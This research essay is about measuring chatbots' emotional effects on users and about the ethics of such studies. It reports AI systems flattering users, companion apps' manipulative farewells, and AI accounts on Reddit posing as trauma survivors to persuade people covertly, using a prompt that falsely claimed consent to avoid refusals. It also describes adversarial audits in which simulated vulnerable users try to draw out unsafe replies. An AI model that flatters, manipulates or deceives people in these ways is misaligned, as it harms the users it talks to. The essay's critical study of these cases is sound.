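Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked for changes within conversations. The company used Claude to sort about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, and classed 131,484 (2.9%) as affective, meaning that people wanted things like relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

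Such percentages depend heavily on how emotional use is defined. In a later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations, people asked for personal advice in about 6%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* But that category included questions about health and personal finance, so the higher figure doesn't show that emotional use had doubled.

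In its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), Anthropic used a small Claude model to rate the tone of users' messages on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). Anthropic then compared each user's first three messages with their last three, in conversations with at least six user messages and no roleplay. A change from "negative" to "neutral" would score +0.5. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. The most common result was no change, and large swings were rare.

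The prompt's instructions were to rate only how people expressed themselves and to ignore what they were talking about. One example in the prompt was "I feel such peace thinking about death", which counts as positive. This rule makes sense for measuring tone, but a despairing person who became calm about dying would appear to have improved.

Anthropic also tested the model on standard collections of labelled text. It correctly classified 92% of film reviews when the only options were positive and negative, and 68% of tweets when neutral was also an option. These tests measure how well the model judges text, but they don't show whether its ratings match what writers feel.

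Anthropic said its analysis covered only the language people used in single conversations, so it couldn't show that people felt better, that any benefit lasted or that Claude had caused it. The company also hadn't studied dependence. It noted that people may describe a problem at the start and then discuss it in more neutral language. Their scores would rise even if their feelings didn't change.

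Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but the reassurance is limited. A flattering chatbot might produce the same slight improvement, given how much people liked the sycophantic advice in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Anthropic's analysis also left out anyone who got upset and quit before their sixth message.

A randomised comparison would control for how conversations naturally develop, but the tone of people's writing can still differ from how they feel. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial, compared a chatbot designed to teach mindfulness skills with a general one. The tone of people's writing improved more with the mindfulness chatbot, but their mood ratings, given by choosing an emoji, didn't differ significantly between the groups. The emoji scale may have been too coarse to detect a real difference, or the chatbot may have taught people to write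 more calmly without making them feel calmer.

### Emotion words and feelings

Before language models, researchers often measured emotion by counting words. The most common program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, calculates the share of words in a text that appear on its lists of positive and negative emotion words. Facebook's experiment on users' news feeds used such counts. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) describes another study, which found more positive words in morning tweets and concluded that most people are in a better mood then.

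*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption in 311 people who rated their feelings throughout the day. Their ratings did not predict the emotion words in their Facebook posts, and the words did not predict their later ratings. But human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did track people's feelings, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed.

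More data may not help. When Kross and colleagues simulated much larger samples, they found significant relationships, but in three of the six models the relationship was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Other studies have found a weak link or none between the emotion words people use and how they say they feel. *The Language of Well-Being* found no significant link in recordings of 185 students' everyday speech. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users.

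*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) tested language under conditions more favorable to detecting emotion. The researchers asked 60 people to rate their emotions ten times a day for two weeks and, after each rating, to record a minute of speech about what they had done and how it made them feel. They also collected what people typed on their phones. The correlations between language and emotion still reached only 0.25, so the best single feature accounted for about 6% of the variation (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

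*Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* found somewhat better results in patients with depression who were having sleep deprivation therapy. Patients who used more positive words reported better moods, and those who used more negative words reported worse moods, with standardised effects of 0.09 to 0.28. Perhaps the patients' moods changed more, which would make a relationship easier to detect. Even so, the effects are too small to tell how one person feels from one message.

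Language models take context into account, so they shouldn't mistake "I'm not happy" for a happy sentence. In the study where people labelled the emotions in their own social media posts, Li and colleagues also tested five models from 2023 and 2024. Averaged across emotions, the models identified 50% of the emotions the writers had reported, whereas human readers identified 24% to 29%. But only 38% of the models' labels matched the writers' own, about the same as for human readers. The models identified more emotions mainly because they assigned labels more readily.

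Newer models may well do better, but *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion apps, still relies on self-report for emotions. It argues that software can often detect risky behaviour in a chat, but that text expresses emotions only weakly.

### Predicting how empathic a chat felt

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict users' own empathy ratings from a transcript. For the study, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with a chatbot about real tasks and problems. After each conversation, they rated the empathy of every reply on seven dimensions, such as whether the chatbot understood their feelings and remembered what they had told it.

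GPT-4o then read the 672 conversations that the researchers could anonymise and predicted the average rating for each, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' ratings. It chose the right level 48.7% of the time, but always answering "very good" would have been right 47% of the time.

The model was also within one level of the right answer 96% of the time, which Suh and colleagues describe as strong. But 652 of the 672 conversations were rated neutral, good or very good, so always answering "good" would have been within one level 97% of the time. The correlation is better evidence that the model detected some differences between conversations, since a constant answer can't rank them.

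Some of the missing information was never in the transcripts. One participant marked a reply down for not including videos, but hadn't asked the chatbot for any. The same participant typed "simple steps to adopt" when asking about leadership skills, and the chatbot interpreted it as a question about adopting a child. A model could detect that misunderstanding once the user had explained it, but nothing in the transcript would show that the user wanted videos.

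The researchers also recorded people's moods before and after every conversation, but they tested the model only on empathy ratings. Predicting the change in mood would have come closer to measuring emotional impact.

### When a model plays the distressed user

Real conversations with people in crisis are rare and private, so there are few to run classifiers on. Researchers can simulate such conversations by having one model play the user, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they audited companion apps. A second model is the chatbot under test, and a third usually scores its replies.

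Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built a system of this kind called SIM-VAIL. Its simulated users have one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each also has one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a harmful belief, becoming emotionally dependent on it, or getting help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots:

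5 × 6 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations

Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. Each conversation ended when the model judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations. For concerning behaviour, the scores for single replies agreed with those of 27 clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

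The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. They showed much less concerning behaviour with a simulated healthy user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Risk was highest when normally supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem. For instance, enthusiasm might encourage most people but could be dangerous for someone with mania who has a reckless plan and has stopped sleeping.

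Risk also rose as conversations went on, which the many safety tests that use only a single message can't detect. But the simulated user was trying to cause a failure, so the scores don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use or how quickly an ordinary conversation would deteriorate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour (1.02) in a test where Claude models played the user and did the scoring. The next-best chatbot scored 3.02. To check for favouritism, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9, still below 3.02. They conclude that this rules out favouritism, but the 3.02 came from the original test with Claude models, and a fair comparison would have had GPT-5 test the other chatbots too. Scores from another OpenAI model did correlate closely with Claude's (0.91), so a biased judge is less of a concern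 than a simulated user that is easier for chatbots from its own model family to handle.

Tests like this are good for screening models before release, without exposing a vulnerable person to a bad reply. Developers can check whether a new version encourages delusions, invites dependence or misses signs of suicide risk, and can repeat the same scenario after changing the model.

### Why a simulated mood isn't a human one

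Some tests also track how the simulated user's emotions change. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025), for example, puts simulated users in 14 distressing situations, adds disturbing events and follows their emotional state through the conversation. A chatbot whose simulated users cheer up may be good at comforting people.

But a simulated user's mood comes partly from its instructions. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the simulated user gets new instructions at every turn about how distressed to be. In the opening phase, it is told to send dull, practical messages and gradually reveal hints of loneliness. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional support, lets the simulated user respond more freely. But if software detects that the chatbot has made something up, the simulated user is still told to express doubt or confusion, even though real people often don't notice when this happens.

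Even without a script, the simulated user's mood would be a model's prediction of what a person might write next. If people in the model's training text usually thank those who comfort them, the model will tend to produce thanks after a comforting reply. The test would then favour replies that look comforting, whether or not they help. The *SENSE-7* participants had wishes they never mentioned, but a simulated user has such wishes only if someone writes them in or the model invents them. The simulation also ends with the chat, so it can't show whether a person would feel worse later.

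The clinicians who rated SIM-VAIL's conversations thought that 44% read as genuine and only 1% were clearly artificial. But they were judging whether a person could have written the messages, so their ratings don't show whether a person would have reacted that way to the same reply.

Researchers could test whether simulated users react as people do by showing the same replies to simulated users and volunteers, then checking whether the replies that improve one group's mood also improve the other's. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for disagreement, and cites earlier work in which researchers call simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones. Such a check would be fairly easy for mild feelings but much harder for severe distress, because researchers would have to send potentially harmful replies to people who were already struggling.

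## Whether the measures agree and how to combine them

When researchers record feelings and bodily responses in the same people, the two are usually correlated, but too weakly for one to replace the other. The conflicting results in the AI experiments, such as skin conductance rising while people felt less supported, are therefore fairly normal.

### How closely feelings and the body move together

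In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) showed 51 people 56 photographs ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant. After each one, people rated how pleasant and how intense their reaction was. Sensors recorded their pupil responses, heart rate and skin conductance.

Pupils widened more when people reported more arousal, and heart rate slowed more when they felt worse. Skin responses were larger when feelings were more intense or more unpleasant. These links were modest and varied a lot between people. The bodily signals were hardly correlated with each other. For example, the size of someone's skin response to a picture didn't predict how much their pupils widened.

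The paper gives regression slopes for these links, not correlations. Cuve and colleagues also looked for the main patterns across all five measures. In the largest pattern, which explained 29% of the variation, ratings and bodily signals varied together. The second pattern explained 25% and was almost entirely bodily, with ratings contributing less than 1%. The researchers think this second pattern may be the orienting response, an automatic reaction to anything new or important. A chatbot's reply could presumably trigger that response just by appearing on the screen.

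A single rating per picture misses changes from one moment to the next. *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine studies in which people turned a dial to show how they felt from second to second. For each person, researchers correlated the dial readings with visible expressions (mostly in the face), bodily signals or both. The table shows the average correlations.

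| Situation | Feeling and expression | Feeling and body |
|---|---|---|
| All the American studies | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 160 women watching a film | 0.49 | 0.41 (skin conductance) |
| The same women giving a stressful speech | 0.17 | −0.01 (skin conductance) |
| Strangers discussing an upsetting film | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The conversation is the closest of these to talking with a chatbot, and people's feelings during it agreed only weakly with both their expressions and their bodily signals. The researchers told some participants to hide or rethink their feelings, which may have weakened the agreement. But agreement also dropped in the speech. Talking moves the face and changes breathing, and people control their expressions when they have an audience. Silently reading a text reply is probably more like watching a film, and using a voice assistant more like giving the speech.

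The direction of the relationship can also change with the emotion. Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005), in *The tie that binds*, studied 59 women watching amusing and sad scenes. Skin conductance rose with amusement (correlation 0.51) but fell as the women felt sadder (−0.39). A chatbot that gave someone sad news might therefore lower their skin conductance.

Even the modest averages may be too high. Sweating lags behind feeling, so researchers typically shift one recording against the other by up to ten seconds in either direction and keep the largest of the 21 correlations. That correlation can be large even if the signals are unrelated, especially if researchers ignore whether it is positive or negative. In a Japanese study, the average correlation between arousal ratings and skin conductance during an anger film was 0.62 when the researchers ignored the sign and −0.07 when they kept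 it. The three American studies that ignored the sign found correlations of 0.33 to 0.43 between feelings and bodily responses. The three that kept it found average correlations of 0.09 to 0.29, though they also used different tasks.

*Accessible Neurobehavioral Anger-Related Markers for Vulnerability to Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms* reports an average correlation of only 0.12 between anger and heart rate in 41 people watching a film that made them angry. They rated their anger during a second viewing, so imperfect memory could explain part of the weak correlation. In *Capturing emotion coherence in daily life*, participants wore sensors over four weeks. Their feelings and bodily signals agreed on average, but the strength of agreement varied substantially from person to person.

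### Why the agreement is weak

One explanation is noise. Random errors in two measures weaken the correlation between them:

visible correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If feelings and bodily signals were perfectly correlated, an observed correlation of 0.28 would mean that both measures had a reliability of about 0.28, which is very poor. Mauss and colleagues agree that noise makes the figures too low. Averaging over longer periods should remove brief random errors, but in the film study of 160 women it raised the correlation between feelings and skin conductance only from 0.40 with one-second readings to 0.45 with 15-second averages. Slower errors, such as those caused by a room gradually warming up, would remain after this averaging.

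Another explanation is that researchers often compare different people when they should compare different moments in the same person. Suppose bad news raises Ann's skin conductance from 2 to 3 units and Bea's from 10 to 11, and Ann is more upset. Each woman sweats more as she gets more upset, but comparing the two suggests that more upset people sweat less. Mauss and colleagues found that comparisons between people typically show a weak link, or none, between feelings and bodily responses. This explanation can't account for the 0.28, though, because that figure comes from comparing moments within each person.

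The remaining explanation is that feelings and bodily responses come from partly separate systems, so they may not agree. *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* (Cho, Van Doren and colleagues, 2018) describes a theory with two such systems. A fast, automatic one controls the body, and a slower, more conscious one produces feelings and deliberate behaviour. If so, measures should agree well within each system and poorly between them. The closer match between feelings and facial expressions fits this theory, but the weak links that Cuve and colleagues found among bodily signals don't. There may be more than two systems, since Michalska and Díaz point out that drugs can block the rise in heart rate during stress without blocking the skin response.

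Better experiments could tell these explanations apart. If noise is the main problem, correlations should rise towards 1 as researchers add sensors and repeat their measurements. If the analysis is the problem, the same recordings should show strong agreement within people and weak agreement between them. If the systems are separate, agreement should stay limited even with reliable measures, and researchers should be able to change one response without changing the other. Researchers should also compare one person's ratings with another person's bodily signals, as Mauss and colleagues suggest. If these mismatched pairs agree as well as pairs from the same person, the film is driving both responses, and the agreement isn't evidence that the two are connected within a person.

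The evidence best fits the view that loosely connected systems produce emotional responses, with noise further weakening the correlations between measures. Telling people to suppress their emotions reduced agreement in two studies. Only two of five studies found any sign that agreement is stronger when emotions are more intense, as it should be if a single mechanism drove every response. Agreement was often about as high during supposedly neutral films as during emotional ones, although the neutral films may have been boring enough to annoy people.

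### Testing several emotions with several methods

Two scores can agree just because they were collected the same way. If people rate both their sadness and their anger, the two ratings may be similar because some people use high numbers for everything. According to *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that every test score mixes what researchers want to measure with the method they use. Their multitrait-multimethod test separates the two by measuring several things in several ways.

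Suppose people read upsetting chatbot replies and rate their own sadness and anger, while trained coders rate both emotions from videos of the readers' faces. The table gives invented correlations for two possible outcomes.

| Scores compared | If the measures work | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Own sadness rating and coders' sadness rating | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Own anger rating and coders' anger rating | 0.55 | 0.28 |
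| Own sadness rating and own anger rating | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Coders' sadness rating and coders' anger rating | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Own sadness rating and coders' anger rating | 0.15 | 0.27 |

When the measures work, scores for the same emotion correlate across raters, and scores for different emotions don't. In the right-hand column, the scores depend mostly on who gave them. The coders' anger ratings also predict people's own sadness almost as well as the coders' sadness ratings do, so the coders may be able to tell that someone is upset but not which emotion they feel.

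Real results can resemble the right-hand column. In *Teachers' Judgments of Students' School-Wellbeing, Social Inclusion, and Academic Self-Concept*, two teachers rated how pupils saw their own academic ability. The teachers' ratings correlated at 0.58 with each other, but only about 0.34 with the pupils' own answers.

Bodily signals are harder to test this way because most of them don't measure specific emotions. Researchers can use valence and arousal instead. *Exploration of Emotion Dynamics Sensing Using Trapezius EMG and Fingertip Temperature* found that valence ratings were associated with facial muscle activity, and arousal ratings with skin conductance and fingertip temperature, as researchers would hope. But a signal that measures only one of the two dimensions leaves gaps in the table, so researchers can't check how much of its score comes from the method.

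For chatbot research, the test should compare replies as well as people. Researchers could show several dozen replies to large groups, average each measure for each reply, and correlate the averages. This would show whether the replies that make people say they are sad also make them look sad.

### How many people a study needs

To compare two groups of equal size, researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each group from *d*, the difference they want to detect in standard deviations:

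*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of several effects in the chatbot trials, the required sample is 15.68 / 0.04 = 392 people per group.

That figure assumes a perfectly reliable measure. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If it is 0.5, the other half is noise, which makes the scores more spread out and the same effect look smaller:

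visible difference = 0.2 × √0.5 ≈ 0.14

The study then needs 15.68 / 0.02 = 784 people per group. Halving the reliability doubles the number of people.

Taking more measurements can help. The average of two readings, each with a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors, has a reliability of 0.67, which reduces the number to 588. But more readings can't fully replace more people. In *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026) plan to show each participant many pictures, which they note will improve the estimate for each person but won't add independent people to the comparison between groups. They calculate that with 40 people per group, they can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.63 standard deviations. Several of the AI experiments with sensors had fewer than 40 people per group.

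### Choosing and combining measures

Each family of measures is useful for something different.

| Measure | What it reaches | Timing | Main confound | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Felt experience | Immediate to months later | Memory, wanting to please | Low | How people feel now |
| Skin and heart sensors | Arousal | Seconds to minutes | Movement, surprise | High per person | Reactions to one message or session |
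| Facial muscle sensors | Valence | Under a second | Talking, concentration | High per person | Whether a message feels bad as people read it |
| Voice recordings | Arousal | The next spoken turn | Background noise, adapting to a machine | Moderate | Spoken conversations |
| Behaviour | What people choose to do | Seconds to months | Politeness, habit | Low in an app, high outside it | Practical consequences |
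| Expert coding | What messages express | Any time afterwards | Feelings that people don't put into words | High per message | Identifying a chatbot's tactics |
| Classifiers | What messages express, at scale | Any time afterwards | Confusing tone with feeling | Low per message | Trends across many conversations |
| Health records | Severe harm | Weeks to years | What clinicians ask about and write down | Moderate, with restricted access | Rare, serious cases |

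Averaging all the measures into one emotion score can hide an effect. If a reply slows the heart and increases sweating, the two changes may cancel out. Mauss and colleagues recommend analysing bodily signals separately for this reason.

Analysing each measure separately increases the risk of a false positive. If a significant result on either of two unrelated measures counts as a positive finding, that risk rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. Requiring significant results on both avoids this increase but misses more real effects. If each measure has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the chance that both do is 0.8² = 64%. The simplest solution is to choose one main measure before collecting data and use the others to help interpret the result.

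### A study of two wordings of the same bad news

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant can make bad news less unpleasant by being gentle. They could give everyone in a study a real chance to win £20, draw the winners at random and have the assistant tell the losers in one of two ways:

- **Plain:** "You didn't win the £20 bonus. The draw was random, and the study continues on the next page."
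- **Gentle:** "I'm sorry, you didn't win the £20 bonus. The draw was random, and it's natural to feel disappointed."

Both versions have 18 words and give the same bad news. Everyone would know they were talking to an AI, and the software would pick the wording at random.

The primary outcome would be each participant's answer to "How do you feel right now?", from 0 (very unpleasant) to 100 (very pleasant), straight after the message. The analysis would adjust for their answer to the same question before the draw. Self-report is a sensible main measure here because the question is about a current feeling, few people would be embarrassed to admit that losing £20 annoyed them, and it is cheap enough for a large study. If the rating has a reliability of 0.8, detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 392 / 0.8 = 490 losers per wording. With one winner in every ten people, the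 researchers would need to recruit about 1,090 people in total.

The other measures would check for problems with the ratings. About 200 of the participants who lost would take part in a laboratory, wearing sensors on the brow and fingers. Everyone would also write a short tip for the next participant, and coders who didn't know which message each writer had received would rate the tips for hostility.

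Researchers have previously measured several reactions to different wordings at the same time. In *The who and what of validation*, people received responses that either accepted or dismissed their emotions. They kept one hand on a dial to show how they felt while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance.

With 100 people per wording, the sensors could reliably detect only measured differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. If the sensors' reliability is 0.5, that corresponds to a true difference of about 0.56, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the body didn't react. The researchers should decide in advance how they would interpret conflicting results.

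| Ratings after the gentle wording | Other result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Brow more relaxed | The gentle wording probably made the news less unpleasant. |
| Better | No difference in the brow | It probably helped, but people may have been polite, or the laboratory group may have been too small. |
| Better | More sweating | This isn't a contradiction. People can feel better and more aroused, or the apology may have surprised them. |
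| Better | More hostile tips | The benefit didn't extend to how people treated others, or the ratings were too kind. The researchers shouldn't recommend the gentle wording yet. |
| Worse | No difference in the brow | Mentioning disappointment may have made people feel it, or only prompted them to report it. |
| No difference | Brow more relaxed | The study didn't find the effect it was looking for. A new study could use the brow as its main measure. |

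Laulan and colleagues' study is a good model for making these decisions in advance. They published their hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before they had any results, and will label any departures from the plan as exploratory. A similar plan here would stop researchers from switching to whichever measure favoured the gentle wording.

The interpretations apply to group averages and shouldn't be used to diagnose individuals. Michalska and Díaz use the term "hypo-awareness" for young people who report little emotion despite typical bodily arousal. But someone who sweats after losing the draw and says they feel fine isn't necessarily unaware of their feelings. In the speech study, the correlation between feelings and skin conductance ranged from −0.95 in one woman to 0.99 in another, so a mismatch after a single message could easily be normal for that person.

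## The ethics of causing distress in order to measure it

Suppose that a companion app's plea to stay seriously distresses 4% of users, while an ordinary goodbye distresses 2%. A randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need about 1,140 people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

In the test, the plea would distress about 23 people who would otherwise have been fine. Researchers can't avoid this, because a causal test of harm has to risk causing some. But if an app sent the plea to ten million users without any test, it would distress an extra 200,000 people at the same rates.

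These numbers seem to favour the trial. But comparing totals isn't enough under research ethics, because the 23 people bear the harm and others get most of the benefit. It also matters whether participants agreed to the risk and whether researchers kept it small.

### Applying the rules to chatbots

In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule requires an ethics committee, known as an institutional review board (IRB), to review most government-funded research on people. Many universities also apply the rule to their other studies. The American Psychological Association's ethics code has more detailed rules on deception.

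Informed consent means people understand what a study involves and freely agree to it. With a chatbot, researchers can't fully describe what participants will read, because the model writes new replies each time. A full description can also change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people are less persuaded when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. A common compromise is to tell people they won't learn everything in advance. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, did this, warned of emotionally charged topics, and said people could stop at any time.

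Ethics committees review a study less strictly if it poses only minimal risk, which the Common Rule defines as no more than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. A warm chatbot may well qualify, since a third of the UK adults in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. But if commercial apps become more manipulative, the same reasoning would allow researchers to be more manipulative too. A safer comparison would be with the daily life of people whose apps aren't manipulative.

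The psychologists' ethics code permits deception only if the study is valuable enough and no other method would work. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress. Under these rules, researchers could conceal that they are comparing two mild chatbot farewells, but not that they are testing whether a chatbot drives people to despair.

Researchers who deceive participants have to explain the deception afterwards (debriefing) and let them withdraw their data. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) hid a chatbot's conversational strategies from participants, then revealed them in stages during an interview so that people could first describe what they thought the chatbot was doing. Debriefing is harder in online studies because someone upset enough to close the browser never reaches it. Researchers can send it later through the recruitment platform,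 but participants may not read it.

Participants also have the right to stop, and some chatbots are designed to make stopping difficult. De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative farewells, which target people who are trying to leave, so the treatment itself can make that right harder to exercise. Their experiment gave people a button that ended the conversation whatever the chatbot wrote, and any similar study needs one.

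### How people fare in upsetting studies

Psychologists have deliberately upset volunteers for decades, usually with sad films, unpleasant memories or false feedback. *The Manipulation of Affect*, a 2020 meta-analysis of 874 samples by Dana Joseph and colleagues, found that procedures for inducing positive or negative feelings changed those feelings by about 1.3 standard deviations on average. That is a large effect, but we can't infer much from it about how long people stay upset.

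The evidence is better for studies that ask about trauma. *Does It Hurt to Ask?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Anna Jaffe and colleagues, combined 70 samples with nearly 74,000 participants. People reported some immediate distress, but it wasn't extreme, and they generally found taking part worthwhile and didn't regret it. Those with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of trauma were more distressed than others.

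Asking about suicide doesn't seem to encourage it. In *The Benefits and Risks of Asking Research Participants About Suicide* (2018), Caroline Blades and colleagues pooled studies that had exposed participants to questions or other material about suicide, and reported that suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards (by 0.13 standard deviations).

Ethics committees can therefore be fairly relaxed about questionnaires on painful subjects, but it is less clear that they can be relaxed about chatbots. The people in these studies had agreed to take part, and most were describing something that had already happened. A chatbot could create a new problem, such as dependence or a false belief, and unlike a film, it can adapt to the person.

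Debriefing sometimes fails to fully undo an experiment's effect on participants. In a classic 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. After learning that the scores meant nothing, those with high scores still rated their ability more highly than those with low scores. The effect mostly disappeared when researchers also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them. *Debriefed but Still Troubled?* (2019), by Stefanie Miketta and Malte Friese, found that false negative feedback about intelligence could leave people feeling worse after a debriefing.

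False beliefs about the world may be easier to correct. Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them thoroughly. The participants' belief in the stories had declined, and small effects on their health plans had disappeared. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), too, everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving. MIT's ethics committee had classed those studies as exempt.

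Attachment is a different problem because there may be no false belief to correct. Participants in the four-week trial knew all along that they were talking to an AI, yet many were sad when the trial ended.

### Facebook's news feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. For one group it hid some posts containing positive words, and for another it hid some containing negative words. It then counted the emotional words in the posts these people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the other group did the reverse. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly one word in a thousand.

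*Laying the groundwork*, which uses the experiment as a teaching case, explains that Facebook presumed users' consent from its terms of use instead of asking them. According to Kashmir Hill in Forbes, the company added "research" to the relevant policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Two of the study's three authors had been at Cornell University, but its ethics board didn't review the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had run it independently. After publishing the study in 2014, the journal issued an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opportunity to opt out.

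Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, wrote that the team never meant to upset anyone and that the benefits might not have justified the anxiety the paper caused. Facebook defended the subject as important but later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* asserts that Facebook's experiment harmed its participants. The average effect was too small to show much harm, but the study was badly suited to detecting harm. It counted words, which barely track how people feel. The tiny average could also hide a serious effect on a few people with depression, and Facebook didn't follow up with them.

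The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended the experiment on the grounds that Facebook's algorithm was already deciding which emotional posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected their mood. An experiment on a small share of users could measure the effect. This is a good argument for doing the research, but not for doing it on people who hadn't volunteered.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit

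People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts, according to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For some posts, a language model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment.

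In an experiment that posted AI-generated comments on Reddit, some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They later apologised more fully and decided not to publish.

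The draft states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university gave a weaker account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, saying the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify it better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September and started the study afterwards. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that nobody sought approval for the switch to personal profiles.

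A university commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that risks such as trauma were minimal, so blocking publication would be disproportionate. It is hard to see how anyone could have known the risks were minimal, because the researchers counted deltas and didn't measure distress. They also dropped every post that its author or the moderators had since deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 and would have excluded any post deleted because of an upsetting exchange.

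The profiling model's instructions, which 404 Media quotes, included the false claim that the users had given informed consent, presumably to stop the model from refusing.

Critics also worried about the forum itself. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to other people. Debriefing participants can't repair that trust, because the damage also affects users who were never in the experiment. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. Researchers who need live conversations can recruit people first. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 participants a chatbot and hid only that some versions would argue against their views.

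### Product tests without an ethics board

Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users and keep whichever performs better. The Common Rule generally doesn't cover such tests when they are privately funded, so no ethics board has to review them. In April 2025, the same month the Zurich study on Reddit came to light, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The study's accounts had posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The update reached far more people and needed no ethical approval.

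People may also judge experiments more harshly than untested changes. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to randomly comparing two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody. If companies conclude that publishing an experiment is riskier than running it, they will run the same tests and publish less.

A company comparing two versions of a product usually hopes that both are good, while a study of harm includes a version that researchers suspect is bad. But a company that tests pleading farewells to increase engagement also has reason to suspect that version is bad. Whether a test needs ethical review should depend on what it does to people, not on whether anyone plans to write a paper about it.

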